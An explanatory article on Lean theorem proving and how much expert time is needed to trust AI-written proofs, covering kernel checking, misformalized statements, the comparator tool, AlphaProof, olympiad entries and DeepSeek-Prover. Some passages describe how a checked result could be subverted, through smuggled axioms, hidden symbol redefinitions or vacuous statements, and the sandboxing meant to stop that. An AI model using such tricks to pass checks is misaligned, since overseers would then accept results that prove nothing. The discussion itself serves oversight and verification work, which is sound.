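# Formal theorem proving and the cost of expert checking

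## How a proof assistant divides checking between expert and machine

Formal theorem proving means writing mathematics in a language so exact that a computer program, called a proof assistant, can check every step of a proof. Logicians and computer scientists have built proof assistants since the late 1960s, but for most of that time people had to translate each proof into the formal language by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres, took about 20 work-years, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). In 2026 AI systems took over much of this translation, which mathematicians call autoformalization, and they now also write new proofs in formal languages.

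Formal theorem proving bears on a general difficulty in overseeing AI. AI systems can produce long and difficult work far faster than experts can read it. If the only way to decide whether to rely on that work is for an expert to read all of it, the hours needed grow with its length and difficulty.

Checking a long proof took experts a lot of time even before AI. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages and took months to verify, according to *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, by the AI company Anthropic. Wiles had presented an earlier version in June 1993. After several mathematicians had spent two months checking it, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap, and Wiles spent a year trying to close it, first alone and then with Richard Taylor. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told Anthropic that checking mathematics written by language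 models is now typically an "extremely costly human-led process".

In August 2026 Anthropic's model Claude wrote a 13-million-line formal proof of the same theorem in 11 days. Reading it at ten seconds a line would take about 36,000 hours, or 18 working years. Buzzard nevertheless accepts that it proves the theorem, because a computer checked the steps and people only had to settle what the theorem's statement meant. If this arrangement holds in general, the expert checking cost (the hours of qualified human time needed before a result can be accepted) stays flat as proofs become longer or harder to find. Mathematics would then be the most favorable case for overseeing AI work that people cannot read in full.

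### Statements, proofs and the kernel

Lean is the proof assistant most popular among mathematicians. Leonardo de Moura introduced it in 2013 while at Microsoft, which made it open source. It is also a programming language, and the two roles are closer than they sound. In programming, a type is a label for a kind of data, such as a whole number or a piece of text, and a compiler refuses a program that puts text where a number belongs. Lean extends the idea to mathematics: a statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a piece of data of that type. Here is a very small theorem:

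```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P :=
  fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The first line, up to `:=`, is the formal statement that for any propositions P and Q, if "P and Q" holds, then "Q and P" holds. The second line is the proof term, the object that counts as the proof. It is a function that takes `h`, a proof of "P and Q", and returns its two halves in reverse order. To check the theorem, Lean works out the function's type from its parts. `h.2` proves Q and `h.1` proves P, so the pair proves "Q and P", which matches the statement. If the pair were `⟨h.1, h.2⟩` instead, the types would not match and Lean would reject the proof.

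Few people write long proof terms by hand. Instead, they write tactics, which are commands such as "split into cases" or "simplify" that each run a program to build part of the term. Tactics can be complicated and contain bugs, but this doesn't harm the result because the kernel still has to check the finished term. The kernel is a small program that, according to the Lean reference manual, only checks proof terms. The handbook *Type Checking in Lean 4* traces this design to the de Bruijn criterion, which allows the search for a proof to be complicated and unreliable as long as a small checker verifies the result. Rocq, another widely used proof assistant, has the same separation. The kernel applies the same checks whether a person, a tactic or a team of AI agents produced the term, so none of them has to be trusted.

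The kernel is small enough for outside programmers to write their own versions and compare results. It is still software, and it has had at least one serious flaw, described in a later section.

Authors can also leave holes by writing `sorry` in place of a proof, and the file will still compile, with a warning. Lean's *Fermat's Last Theorem* page, part of a collection of problems for others to solve, states the theorem and uses `sorry` for the proof. Lean turns each `sorry` into a use of `sorryAx`, an axiom, which is an assumption accepted without proof. This makes holes easy to find, because the command `#print axioms` lists every axiom on which a theorem depends, including those it inherits from other theorems. Ordinary Lean mathematics rests on three axioms: one makes logically equivalent propositions equal, one governs the merging of equivalent objects into a single object, and one is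 a form of the axiom of choice. If `sorryAx` appears in the list, the proof has a gap. Any other axiom beyond these three means that the author assumed something extra. The Lean manual recommends the command because the editor's usual sign of success, a blue double check mark, appears even when a theorem relies on an unfinished one.

This is enough protection against an honest author's mistakes. Lean's developers want stronger checks for unreviewed AI-generated proofs, which the current Lean manual puts in the same "malicious" category as deliberately misleading code. The manual recommends checking such proofs with a tool called comparator. A person writes the theorem's statement in a short challenge file, with `sorry` as its proof, and the AI system supplies a solution file of any length. Comparator builds the solution inside a sandbox, replays the proof through the kernel outside it, and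 confirms that the theorem in the solution is the one in the challenge. The expert therefore reads the challenge file and leaves the solution to the machine. Comparator's settings include a list of permitted axioms, according to its documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package index. According to the manual, the user must still trust Lean's logic, the kernel, comparator and its sandbox, and the person who wrote the challenge file.

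The minimum length of the expert's file depends on the terms used in it. Lean's website displays a proof that there are infinitely many primes, with the statement `∀ n, ∃ p > n, IsPrime p`, meaning that for every number n there is a prime p larger than n. To understand the statement, a reader has to look up `IsPrime`, which the same file defines as a number above 1 that nothing strictly between 1 and itself divides. If the file had defined it as only "a number above 1", the theorem would have kept its name and wording and the kernel would have accepted a trivial proof, but the result would have been worthless.

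The file also defines the factorial, but the expert can ignore that definition. Factorials occur only in the proof, not in the statement, so a wrong definition would either break the proof or make no difference. The expert therefore has to read only the statement, the definitions it uses, and the definitions those use in turn. The number of these lines outside a trusted library is the statement's definitional depth.

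For Lean, the trusted library is Mathlib, a shared collection that by Hales's count holds over 100,000 definitions. Buzzard describes it as "carefully human-expert-checked" in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena. When a statement uses Mathlib's definition of prime numbers or continuous functions, an expert can take the meaning of those terms as settled. Only the definitions need this trust, because the kernel checks Mathlib's theorems like any others.

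### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

A statement can go wrong in very little space. The post on Xena has an example that amounts to this, with Mathlib already loaded:

```
def FermatClaim : Prop :=
  ∀ n a b c : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The first line declares and names a proposition. The second reads: for all natural numbers n, a, b and c, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. This statement is false, although it compiles and looks like Fermat's claim. Fermat's claim is about positive whole numbers, whereas Lean's natural numbers, written ℕ, begin at 0. A counterexample is a = b = c = 0 and n = 3, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

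Compilation shows only that the statement is well formed, and a false statement can be well formed. A *proof* of this statement would not compile. Buzzard remarks that mathematicians use "theorem" for both the statement and the proof, which makes the distinction easy to miss.

The repair is to exclude zero:

```
def FermatClaim : Prop :=
  ∀ n a b c : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → 0 < a → 0 < b → 0 < c →
    a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
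```

Requiring only that c be positive would exclude the counterexample with three zeros, but the statement would still be false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Requiring a and b to be positive is enough to fix the statement, which makes the condition on c redundant. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) reproduces the version that Claude proved, which requires all three numbers to be positive. Mathlib has its own statement of the theorem, which rules out "nontrivial" solutions, and Anthropic used comparator to confirm that Claude's proof established that statement.

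A misformalization is a formal statement that doesn't express what its author meant. Buzzard's example is of the less dangerous kind. It is false, so a sound kernel will never accept a proof of it, and an AI system working on it may well find the counterexample. A misformalization that happens to be true is more dangerous. Suppose a typo changes the hypothesis `0 < a` to `a < 0`, where `a` is a natural number. No natural number is less than zero, so the statement is vacuously true, and the kernel will accept a one-line proof of it. Only a person who reads the statement, or some other check on its meaning, can catch the error before the result is announced.

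Buzzard thinks any mathematician competent in Lean would catch the missing condition in his two lines, and that such a reader can usually compare a formal statement with its original easily. Jireh Loreaux made a similar point about Fermat's Last Theorem well before anyone had formalized a proof. In the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive (2023), he predicted that mathematicians would accept a formal proof quickly because the statement involves such simple objects, but he called it "folly" to think that nothing in formal verification needs human checking. He joked about a proof that depends on a stray default setting somewhere in 500 files of code. A similar problem can arise because Lean lets authors change what a symbol such as `+` refers to. *Type Checking in Lean 4* warns that someone could do this deliberately, by burying a redefinition where no referee will look or by using a character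 that merely resembles the expected one. Comparator prevents this if the expert writes the challenge file and it draws only on a trusted library, because the file and the library then determine what every symbol means.

### A simple cost model

The division of labor can go into a formula. Let *H* be the expert hours that one result requires:

*H* = *r* × (*S* + *D*) + *F* / *N*

Here *S* is the number of lines in the formal statement, and *D* is its definitional depth, the number of lines of definitions that nobody has yet vouched for. The reading rate *r* is the time an expert needs per line. *F* is the time spent once on work that all results share, chiefly auditing the kernel and reviewing the library, and *N* is the number of results that share it. The length of the proof, *L*, affects only the machine's time, which grows with *L*.

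At an illustrative reading rate of one minute per line, an expert could read the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in perhaps five minutes, although its proof runs to 13 million lines. The statement is about five lines long and uses nothing outside Mathlib, so *D* is zero. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the one-line statement of the goal was the only Lean that people wrote during the run. A statement that rests on 5,000 lines of new definitions would take 83 hours to read at the same rate, even if its proof were a single page. In this model, the time an expert needs to check a result depends almost entirely on *D*. Some statements do rest on roughly that many lines of definitions, and a later section discusses them.

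Experts also have to learn to read Lean, but only once, and it may not take long. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, the mathematician Mitchell Taylor (2026) estimates that about 10 hours of class time taught him enough to later check with confidence that AI systems had correctly formalized his own research papers. He adds that he was probably the worst student in the class. But because he wrote the papers, he already knew exactly what each theorem should say. Someone new to the field would have to learn that first.

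Machine time costs less than expert time, but it isn't free. When Buzzard tried to compile the Fermat proof on his own computer, it ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. In *We have proof automation now*, Adam Langley (2026), writing about software verification, agrees that once a statement is correct, only the existence of a proof matters, at least in theory. He makes two exceptions. A sufficiently complicated proof can exceed what the checker can handle, and when the verified code changes, someone has to update its proofs. In either case, a longer proof could take more of an expert's time.

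In ordinary refereeing, by contrast, the referee spends little time on the statement, which is already in a language both parties share, and nearly all of it on the proof. A proof for human readers omits whatever its author thinks obvious, so the referee has to reconstruct the missing steps. Each step takes longer when the mathematics is harder, so the total time grows with the proof's length multiplied by its difficulty. A proof assistant removes this work but adds a task that the machine cannot do, which is comparing the formal statement with the informal one. The added work can be substantial. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, examined a large release of AI-written mathematics by OpenAI and found that many of the informal results differ from their formal counterparts, some subtly and some significantly. An expert who reads only the paper therefore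 cannot assume that the Lean code says the same thing.

The formula makes two simplifications. It treats *r* as a constant, although a definition that builds on ten others is surely slower to read than ten separate ones, and careful readers often test a definition on examples as well as reading it. It also covers only the work of accepting a result as true, not the understanding a referee usually gains from working through a proof. Avigad and colleagues describe a case of acceptance without understanding. They find OpenAI's written solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, on whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, mostly incomprehensible, yet the accompanying Lean proof leaves little doubt that it is correct. That may be good enough for oversight, though they don't think it is good enough for mathematics.

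### Three meanings of "flat"

"The checking cost is flat" can mean at least three things, and a case that supports one may be irrelevant to the others.

One meaning of the claim is that the expert's time does not depend on the length of the proof. If the statement stays the same and the proof grows from a thousand lines to ten million, the expert's hours should not change. Evidence against this would be experts spending more time on longer proofs of equally simple statements. They might have to restructure a proof that the checker cannot finish, or go through it by hand because a flaw in the kernel had made them suspicious of long machine-written arguments. Finding a flaw would not by itself refute the claim. If the repair takes the same time however long the proofs are, that time belongs in *F*.

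Another is that the cost does not rise with the difficulty of finding the proof. Difficulty is distinct from length, since a hard problem can have a short solution and a routine one can have a long solution. Fermat's Last Theorem is an especially favorable example. It resisted proof for over 350 years, yet the *Fermat's Last Theorem Blueprint*, the plan for a formalization that Buzzard leads, notes that Diophantus could have understood the statement some 1,800 years ago. But many other hard problems concern objects that took modern mathematicians decades to define. If definitional depth rises with difficulty across a broad sample of results, so does the cost of checking, even though experts never read the proofs.

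Harder problems can also require more expert checking because of a selection effect. Suppose that 5 percent of formal statements contain a slip that makes them trivially provable, and that an AI system always proves those. If it also proves half of the faithful statements, slips account for about 10 percent of the proofs that reach the expert. If the problems are so hard that it proves only 1 percent of the faithful statements, slips account for 84 percent. These numbers are invented, but the direction does not depend on them. The harder the problem, the more likely it is that a proof which passes the kernel proves the wrong thing, and the more carefully someone should read the statement. A misformalization rate among accepted proofs that rises with difficulty would be evidence for this effect, as would experts finding that they must read the statements of famous conjectures two or three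 times.

The last meaning is that expert time per result is flat in the number of results. The formula predicts that this time stays constant or falls slightly, because more results share *F*, but the total still grows. A thousand statements at half an hour each take 500 hours, and an institution with a fixed staff will notice the total first. The per-result claim would be in doubt if new results needed new definitions faster than reviewers could add them to a trusted library, so that *D* gradually rose. It would also be in doubt if *F* grew with use, because a larger library takes more people to maintain and a busier kernel attracts more attempts to get invalid proofs accepted. The clearest sign that the total was straining the staff would be a growing number of proofs that the kernel has accepted but whose statements no qualified person has read.

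## AlphaProof at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for pre-university students that began in 1959. Contestants write proofs for six problems, each worth seven points, over two sessions of four and a half hours. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* reported that two AI systems had together solved four of that year's problems, scoring 28 points out of 42. AlphaProof solved three of the four and wrote its proofs in Lean. Later systems have passed that score, but the case is still a good place to start because DeepMind used both a few thousand formal statements that people wrote or corrected by hand and about 80 million that no expert had reviewed.

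### Proof search as a game

Hubert, Mehta and colleagues published the full account of AlphaProof, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, in November 2025. The program is modeled on AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Both use reinforcement learning, which means they try actions, receive numerical rewards and adjust themselves to earn more. AlphaProof does this in Lean instead of on a game board.

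A state in this game consists of the available hypotheses and the goals still open, as Lean displays them to a user partway through a proof. An action is a single tactic, written as text. Every tactic earns a reward of −1, so shorter proofs score higher. An attempt ends when Lean has verified a complete proof or the computing budget runs out.

Proving the theorem from the previous section, that "P and Q" implies "Q and P", is a very short game. The tactic `intro h` turns "P and Q" into a hypothesis called `h` and leaves "Q and P" as the goal. `constructor` splits that goal into two, Q and P. `exact h.2` closes the first and `exact h.1` closes the second. The proof takes four tactics but scores −3, because only the longest branch counts after a split. Hubert and colleagues chose this rule to encourage splits into parts of similar difficulty. For example, a split into two branches of six tactics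 scores better than a split into branches of two and ten.

A neural network with 3 billion parameters, the proof network, reads the state and produces two outputs. The policy is a set of tactics worth trying, and the value is an estimate of how many tactics remain. Both outputs are fallible, so AlphaProof uses them to guide a search. Each round of the search starts from the original statement and follows promising tactics until it reaches a state it has not yet explored. The network proposes new tactics there, Lean runs them, and the program discards those that fail. It then passes the new value estimate back up the path, so that later rounds can choose better. At each state the search picks the tactic with the highest

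*Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (*n* + 1)

Here *Q* is close to 1 if the tactic seems to lead to a short proof, and shrinks with each further step the proof is likely to need. *P* depends on the probability the network assigned to the tactic. *N* is how often the search has tried any tactic at this state, *n* is how often it has tried this one, and *c* sets the weight of the second term. The first term favors tactics that already look good, while the second favors those the search has rarely tried.

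At an ordinary state, one successful tactic is enough, so computer scientists call it an OR node. A tactic that splits the goal creates an AND node, where every part needs its own proof. At an AND node, AlphaProof replaces *Q* with 1 − *Q*, which directs the search to the part that looks hardest. This makes sense because a single unprovable part makes the work on the others useless.

During its search, AlphaProof uses some private axioms as temporary placeholders, for instance to set one goal aside while it works on another. A finished proof that still relied on them would have a serious gap. DeepMind therefore ran the standard Lean program on a file containing the full statement and the proof, and used a further command to confirm that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. These checks meant that no expert had to follow the search or trust the network that guided it.

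### Eighty million statements without review

DeepMind first trained the proof network to predict text, using about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and mathematics. It then fine-tuned the network on about 300,000 pairs of states and tactics from the human-written proofs in Mathlib, which taught it Lean's syntax and common tactics. The main stage, reinforcement learning, took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to running 4,000 TPUs (Google's specialized AI chips) for 20 days.

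A theorem prover needs a steady supply of new statements, and people had formalized far too few. DeepMind fine-tuned a version of its language model Gemini to translate problems into Lean. During the project, the model turned about 1 million informal problems into about 80 million formal ones, an average of about 80 translations per problem. This took about 100,000 TPU-days, more than the reinforcement learning.

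Experts could not have reviewed a collection of this size. If each statement took a minute to read, one reading would take 1.3 million hours, or roughly 670 working years. Many of the statements were surely wrong. A panel of about three Lean experts graded the translator's output and found 60 percent of its translations correct on 50 IMO problems and 64 percent correct on 50 problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition. If those rates held for the training set, about 30 million of its statements were misformalizations. The true number may be lower, since contest problems are probably harder to translate than the average training problem.

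The translation errors did little harm because the network could still learn from a mistranslated statement. For each attempt, the program chose at random whether to look for a proof or a disproof. Lean then checked the result, and the network learned from whatever succeeded. Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement, so its result is correct even if the translation is wrong. For example, the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem from the previous section is still a usable exercise, because the counterexample with three zeros is a valid disproof.

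DeepMind limited the computing time that AlphaProof wasted on bad statements. According to the settings in Hubert and colleagues' supplement, the program never retried a statement after disproving it. If it could prove a statement every time, such as one that a mistake had made trivial, it cut that statement's priority to a thousandth of that of an interesting one.

DeepMind still tried to make the translations faithful, since faithful ones are better practice for real problems. This required experts, who formalized about 2,500 problems by hand as examples for the translator. Hubert and colleagues then automated part of the review for problems that already had a trusted formal version. The translator produced new versions, and AlphaProof tried to prove each one equivalent to the trusted version. Those that passed became further training examples, which brought the total to about 70,000. This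 method produces many more examples from an expert's work, but an expert must first settle what each problem means.

Translation fidelity may also have affected what AlphaProof became good at. The translator was right on 81 percent of the algebra problems in the IMO sample and 77 percent in number theory, but only 33 percent in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. AlphaProof was also weakest in combinatorics. With its largest computing budget, it solved 73 percent of past IMO problems in algebra, 76 percent in number theory and 20 percent in combinatorics, possibly because it had fewer faithfully translated combinatorics problems to practice on. Combinatorics may also simply be harder to prove in Lean.

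Errors do much more harm in a benchmark. DeepMind tested AlphaProof on three sets of problems that people had formalized by hand: miniF2F, a set of high-school competition problems; PutnamBench; and formal-imo, which DeepMind's own experts wrote to cover 258 past IMO problems. In miniF2F, Hubert and colleagues found some statements that were false and others whose hypotheses contradicted each other. Both kinds of error distort the score, because a prover can never get credit for a false statement but can get credit for one with contradictory hypotheses without solving the intended problem, since anything follows from a contradiction. DeepMind corrected the miniF2F statements before using them and reported several misformalizations in PutnamBench, which its maintainers fixed.

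| Formal statements | Number | Who wrote them | Result of a misformalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training problems | About 80 million | AI translator | Wasted computing time |
| Examples for the translator | About 2,500 | Experts | Worse translations |
| formal-imo benchmark | 258 | Experts | A misleading score |
| IMO 2024, without geometry | 5 | Experts | A proof of the wrong problem |

Not every developer has been so relaxed about training statements. DeepSeek filtered its own before training on them, as the next section describes.

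### Extra practice on one problem

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof could continue learning after its main training through test-time reinforcement learning, in which it trains on variants of the single problem it is trying to solve. Gemini wrote simplified and generalized versions, possible lemmas and analogous problems, while another program made systematic changes to the hypotheses and goals. The most promising variants became the starting point for more, over as many as 15 rounds, producing hundreds of thousands of variants for each target problem. AlphaProof then ran its usual training loop on the variants and the target together until it proved the target.

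Nobody had to check the variants either. A false, trivial or unrelated variant could only waste time, because only a proof of the original statement counted. The same holds for the lemmas in Aristotle, a later Lean prover from the company Harmonic. Aristotle uses a language model to break an informal proof into lemmas and translate each into Lean, often with mistakes (Harmonic Team, 2025). A mistranslated lemma may be useless, but it cannot make the final theorem false.

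In AlphaProof's benchmark results, harder proofs took more machine time but no more human time. With two minutes on one TPU for each problem, AlphaProof solved 33.2 percent of formal-imo. With an average of 500 TPU-days for each problem, including test-time training, it solved 58.3 percent. The same 360,000-fold increase in computation raised its score on the held-out part of PutnamBench from 27.9 to 56.1 percent. The problem statements did not change, and the additional proofs required no additional reading by experts.

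The benchmarks suited AlphaProof, however. Hubert and colleagues note that competition problems draw on a fixed library of familiar concepts, whereas research keeps adding new ones. When the 2024 result came out, Kevin Buzzard wrote in the Lean community's discussion *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (Wieser, 2024) that even the *statements* of the interesting theorems in his area of number theory were "well beyond Lean". Experts would have had to write and review many new definitions before a system like AlphaProof could attempt those theorems. The definitional depth *D* in the earlier formula is close to zero for most olympiad problems and large for the theorems Buzzard had in mind.

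### Stating the 2024 problems

DeepMind froze AlphaProof's main training and its settings before the organizers released the 2024 problems. Its experts then translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected that year's problems, had agreed to judge the solutions. They told DeepMind that they cared more about whether the system could solve formal problems than whether it could translate them. DeepMind also noted that contestants may receive the problems in their own languages. This comparison slightly favors DeepMind, because translating a problem into Lean requires settling details that a French translation can leave open, such as whether the natural numbers include zero.

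Problem 1 asked for all real numbers α such that, for every positive integer *n*, the sum ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊*n*α⌋ is a multiple of *n*. The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. In Lean, the question looks roughly like this:

```
theorem imo_2024_p1 :
    {α : ℝ | ∀ n : ℕ, 0 < n →
      (n : ℤ) ∣ ∑ i ∈ Finset.Icc 1 n, ⌊i * α⌋} = _ := sorry
```

The set on the left contains every α that meets the condition, and the blank on the right is for the answer. Lean users call this format "hard mode"; in easy mode, the statement already includes the answer. Buzzard said he would have been "ripping the claim to shreds" if DeepMind had used easy mode.

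To fill the blank, Gemini generated 500 candidate answers with the help of Python programs. AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each one. This eliminated 99 percent of the wrong answers to Problem 1 and 98 percent of those to Problem 2, but only 7 percent of those to Problem 6. The correct answer to Problem 1 is the even integers.

A person still has to check what the system puts in the blank. If it copied the set on the left to the right-hand side, the equation would be true and the kernel would accept a one-word proof, but the question would remain unanswered. A person can spot this in a moment, but the kernel cannot check it because it requires a judgment about what counts as an answer.

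Problem 5 was much harder to state formally. A snail must cross a board with hidden monsters, and the task is to find how many attempts it needs to be sure of getting across. A formal version has to define what a strategy is and what the snail learns from each failed attempt. Hubert and colleagues report that DeepMind's experts tried for a day to write one, without success, but do not give the total hours that experts spent on the five problems. The formula in the previous section leaves out this time, since it counts the time to read a statement but not the time to write it.

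Myers posted his own Lean version of Problem 5 in the discussion Wieser had started. He warned that it would be easy to make a mistake without also formalizing a solution, because errors in a statement tend to show up when someone tries to prove it. Some weeks later he finished a formal solution and reported finding no mistakes in the statement. His solution was longer than any other IMO formalization then in Mathlib's archive or in Compfiles, a separate collection of competition problems. Testing a statement this way can take far longer than reading it.

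Mathlib lacked several concepts common in olympiad geometry, such as incircles, and many geometry problems were impractical even to state in Lean. DeepMind therefore gave Problem 4 to AlphaGeometry 2, a specialized system that works outside Lean. It found a proof 19 seconds after receiving a formal version of the problem. The 7 points for this proof, out of 28 in total, did not depend on Lean or its kernel.

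### The score and the time limit

AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem (Problems 1, 2 and 6). Only five contestants solved Problem 6, the hardest of the year. Gowers and Myers awarded full marks for all of AlphaProof's solutions. With AlphaGeometry 2's seven points, DeepMind's total was 28, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

AlphaProof failed on both combinatorics problems, 3 and 5. The difficulty of translating such problems can't be the whole explanation, though Scientific American's *AI Reaches Silver-Medal Level at This Year's Math Olympiad* (2024) suggested it might be the reason. Myers considered Problem 3 easy to state in Lean, and AlphaProof also failed on most of the combinatorics problems in formal-imo, where experts had already written the statements. In a side experiment, DeepMind's automatic translator correctly formalized Problems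 1, 2 and 6, the same three that AlphaProof went on to solve.

The most common objection was about time. Students had nine hours for all six problems, whereas AlphaProof needed two to three days of test-time training for each problem it solved. Buzzard asked, half-jokingly, whether anyone could claim a silver medal after taking three days over a problem. Gowers wrote on X that human contestants would undoubtedly have scored higher with that much time, though he also thought the result went well beyond what earlier automatic provers could do. The objection is a good reason not to treat the system as the equal of a silver medalist. It does little to weaken the claim about how much work experts must do to check proofs, because the extra days were machine time.

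In Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad*, which collects reactions to the Nature paper, the AI researcher Ramón López de Mántaras called the result excellent but pointed out that formalizing the problems had taken considerable human expertise. A team of specialists could formalize five short problems. A mathematician without such a team would also have had to get the problems formalized before AlphaProof could start.

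### English and Lean at the 2025 olympiad

A year later, several of the leading systems did not use formal statements. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Gemini read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the students' time limit. IMO coordinators, who also grade the students, gave it 35 points, enough for gold. An experimental OpenAI model reached the same score, and three former IMO medalists graded its proofs, according to Scientific American. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown explained in a post, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, that the company had declined an invitation from the IMO to enter a Lean version of the contest.

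Other companies continued to use Lean. ByteDance's *Seed-Prover* (2025) started from statements that human experts had translated. According to ByteDance Seed (2025), it earned 30 points in three days, a silver-medal score, and solved five problems completely after a longer search. Harmonic's Aristotle also proved five of the six problems, starting from Lean statements that people had written.

Entrants in both groups therefore needed experts' time, but at different stages. DeepMind's Gemini team had no statements to translate, so the experts' work began when the proofs came in. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, written by an olympiad grader, explains that a clean proof along expected lines is quick to grade, while a messy or unusual one takes longer. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said Gemini's proofs were mostly easy to follow.

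AlphaProof's 2024 proofs would have been tedious for a grader to read. The mathematician Floris van Doorn described them as "incredibly ugly" in the discussion under Wieser's announcement. The solution to Problem 2 starts with an induction on the number 12, in which the first case contains all of the substantive argument and the second is trivial. Lean experts had to add comments so that the public could follow the proofs. The kernel could check them without the comments, and their odd style did not affect their validity.

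Lean's kernel only checks whether a proof is complete and valid, so it cannot determine partial credit. ByteDance's official score included 2 points out of 7 for Problem 1. People must therefore have judged how much the unfinished attempt was worth.

The wording of the Lean statements also made the entries difficult to compare. Myers (2025) pointed out in *IMO 2025 problem statements* that all five non-geometry problems in 2025 asked contestants to determine an answer. For each of them, it therefore mattered whether a system had to find the answer (hard mode) or was given it (easy mode). After watching Harmonic's presentation, Myers asked in the discussion *Harmonic* (Meiburg, 2025) whether the company had given its system the answers. The kernel would accept the final theorem in either case, but finding an answer and proving it is a greater achievement than proving one that was supplied.

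Myers wanted all the Lean entrants to use a common set of statements, and said that those who didn't had earned criticism for avoiding comparison. Shared statements would also save expert time. Experts need to write and check a formal statement only once for each problem, however many proofs the systems submit, whereas graders have to read every proof in English. Grading is manageable for a few entrants with proofs of a few pages, and the olympiad already has the staff and marking schemes for it. With thousands of submissions, or proofs of thousands of pages, the Lean statements would take far less expert time.

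By 2026 the olympiad was no longer a hard test for the best systems. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* (2026) reports a perfect score of 42 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. When Cline tested other models on the same problems, the graders had Lean solutions for comparison.

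## DeepSeek-Prover: training on the checker's verdict

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released three versions of an open Lean prover between May 2024 and April 2025. Like AlphaProof, they learned from proofs that Lean had accepted. But while Google DeepMind trained on tens of millions of unreviewed translations, DeepSeek first used a language model to filter out bad ones. In November 2025 it released DeepSeekMath-V2, which writes proofs in ordinary language instead of Lean and uses a trained model to grade them. Comparing the Lean provers with DeepSeekMath-V2 gives some idea of how much expert time a formal checker saves and which problems it leaves out.

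### Filtering statements by machine

In *DeepSeek-Prover*, Xin, Guo and colleagues (2024) started with 869,659 problems from websites of high-school and undergraduate exercises, exams and contests. They favored algebra and number theory because problems with explicit conditions and a clear goal are easier to formalize than those that need intricate definitions. A model with 7 billion parameters translated the problems into Lean. Its first translations were poor, so the team fine-tuned it on Mathlib theorem statements paired with English descriptions that GPT-4 had written from the Lean code.

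Many of the translations were too simple to be useful. The model therefore graded every statement on a five-step scale from "excellent" to "poor", and DeepSeek discarded those with the bottom two grades. The grades closely matched human judgment in a manual review.

Other translations had contradictory hypotheses. One assumed that *every* complex number *z* satisfies *z*² = −1, *z*³ = −1 and *z*⁶ = 1, and also that tan θ = 2√3, and concluded that θ = 5π/3. That conclusion conflicts with the assumed value of tan θ, since the tangent of 5π/3 is −√3. Lean would still accept a proof of the statement, because contradictory hypotheses imply any conclusion.

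To find such cases, DeepSeek replaced each statement's conclusion with `False`, Lean's name for a proposition that has no proof, and asked the model to prove the new statement. In the example, the proof takes one line, because setting *z* = 1 turns the first equation into 1 = −1. If Lean accepted the model's proof, the hypotheses were certainly contradictory, and DeepSeek dropped the original statement. A failed attempt was weaker evidence that the hypotheses were consistent, since the model may have missed the contradiction.

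The two filters left 712,073 statements. Xin and colleagues estimate that at least 20 percent of these, or more than 140,000, were still incorrect. To avoid wasting time on them, the program searched for a proof of each statement and a proof of its negation in parallel, and stopped when either search succeeded. Both kinds of proof became training data for the next version of the model, which then translated and proved more problems. After several rounds, DeepSeek had 8 million formal statements with proofs. The resulting model solved 46.3 percent of the test problems in miniF2F, the high-school competition benchmark, with 64 attempts at each. GPT-4 solved 23.0 percent.

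None of these tests can detect a statement that is true, consistent and reasonably hard but differs from the original problem. As with AlphaProof, such a statement does little harm in training. But a person has to compare the Lean statement with the English problem before anyone relies on the result.

### Learning from rejected proofs

The first version learned only by imitating proofs that Lean had accepted. Version 1.5, which Xin, Ren and colleagues (2024) describe in *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*, also learned from failures. The model wrote 32 proofs of each statement, and each proof earned a reward of 1 if Lean verified it and 0 if not. The reward depended only on Lean's verdict, whereas AlphaProof's reward favors short proofs.

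The training method, group relative policy optimization, scores each proof against the others in its group. In its standard form the score is

*A* = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If Lean accepts 8 of the 32 proofs, the average reward is 0.25, so each accepted proof scores about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. Training then makes the model more likely to write proofs like the accepted ones and less likely to write proofs like the rejected ones. If Lean accepts all 32 or none, every proof scores the same and the model learns nothing from them. DeepSeek therefore kept only statements that the model could already prove some of the time, about 4,500 in total.

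This stage improved the model only slightly. With 128 attempts per problem, the model's score rose from 50.4 to 51.6 percent on miniF2F and from 15.9 to 18.2 percent on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate textbook problems. The base model had scored 29.7 percent on miniF2F, so most of the gain came from the earlier fine-tuning on existing proofs. But many of those were machine-written proofs that Lean had already checked, so that stage also relied partly on Lean's verdicts.

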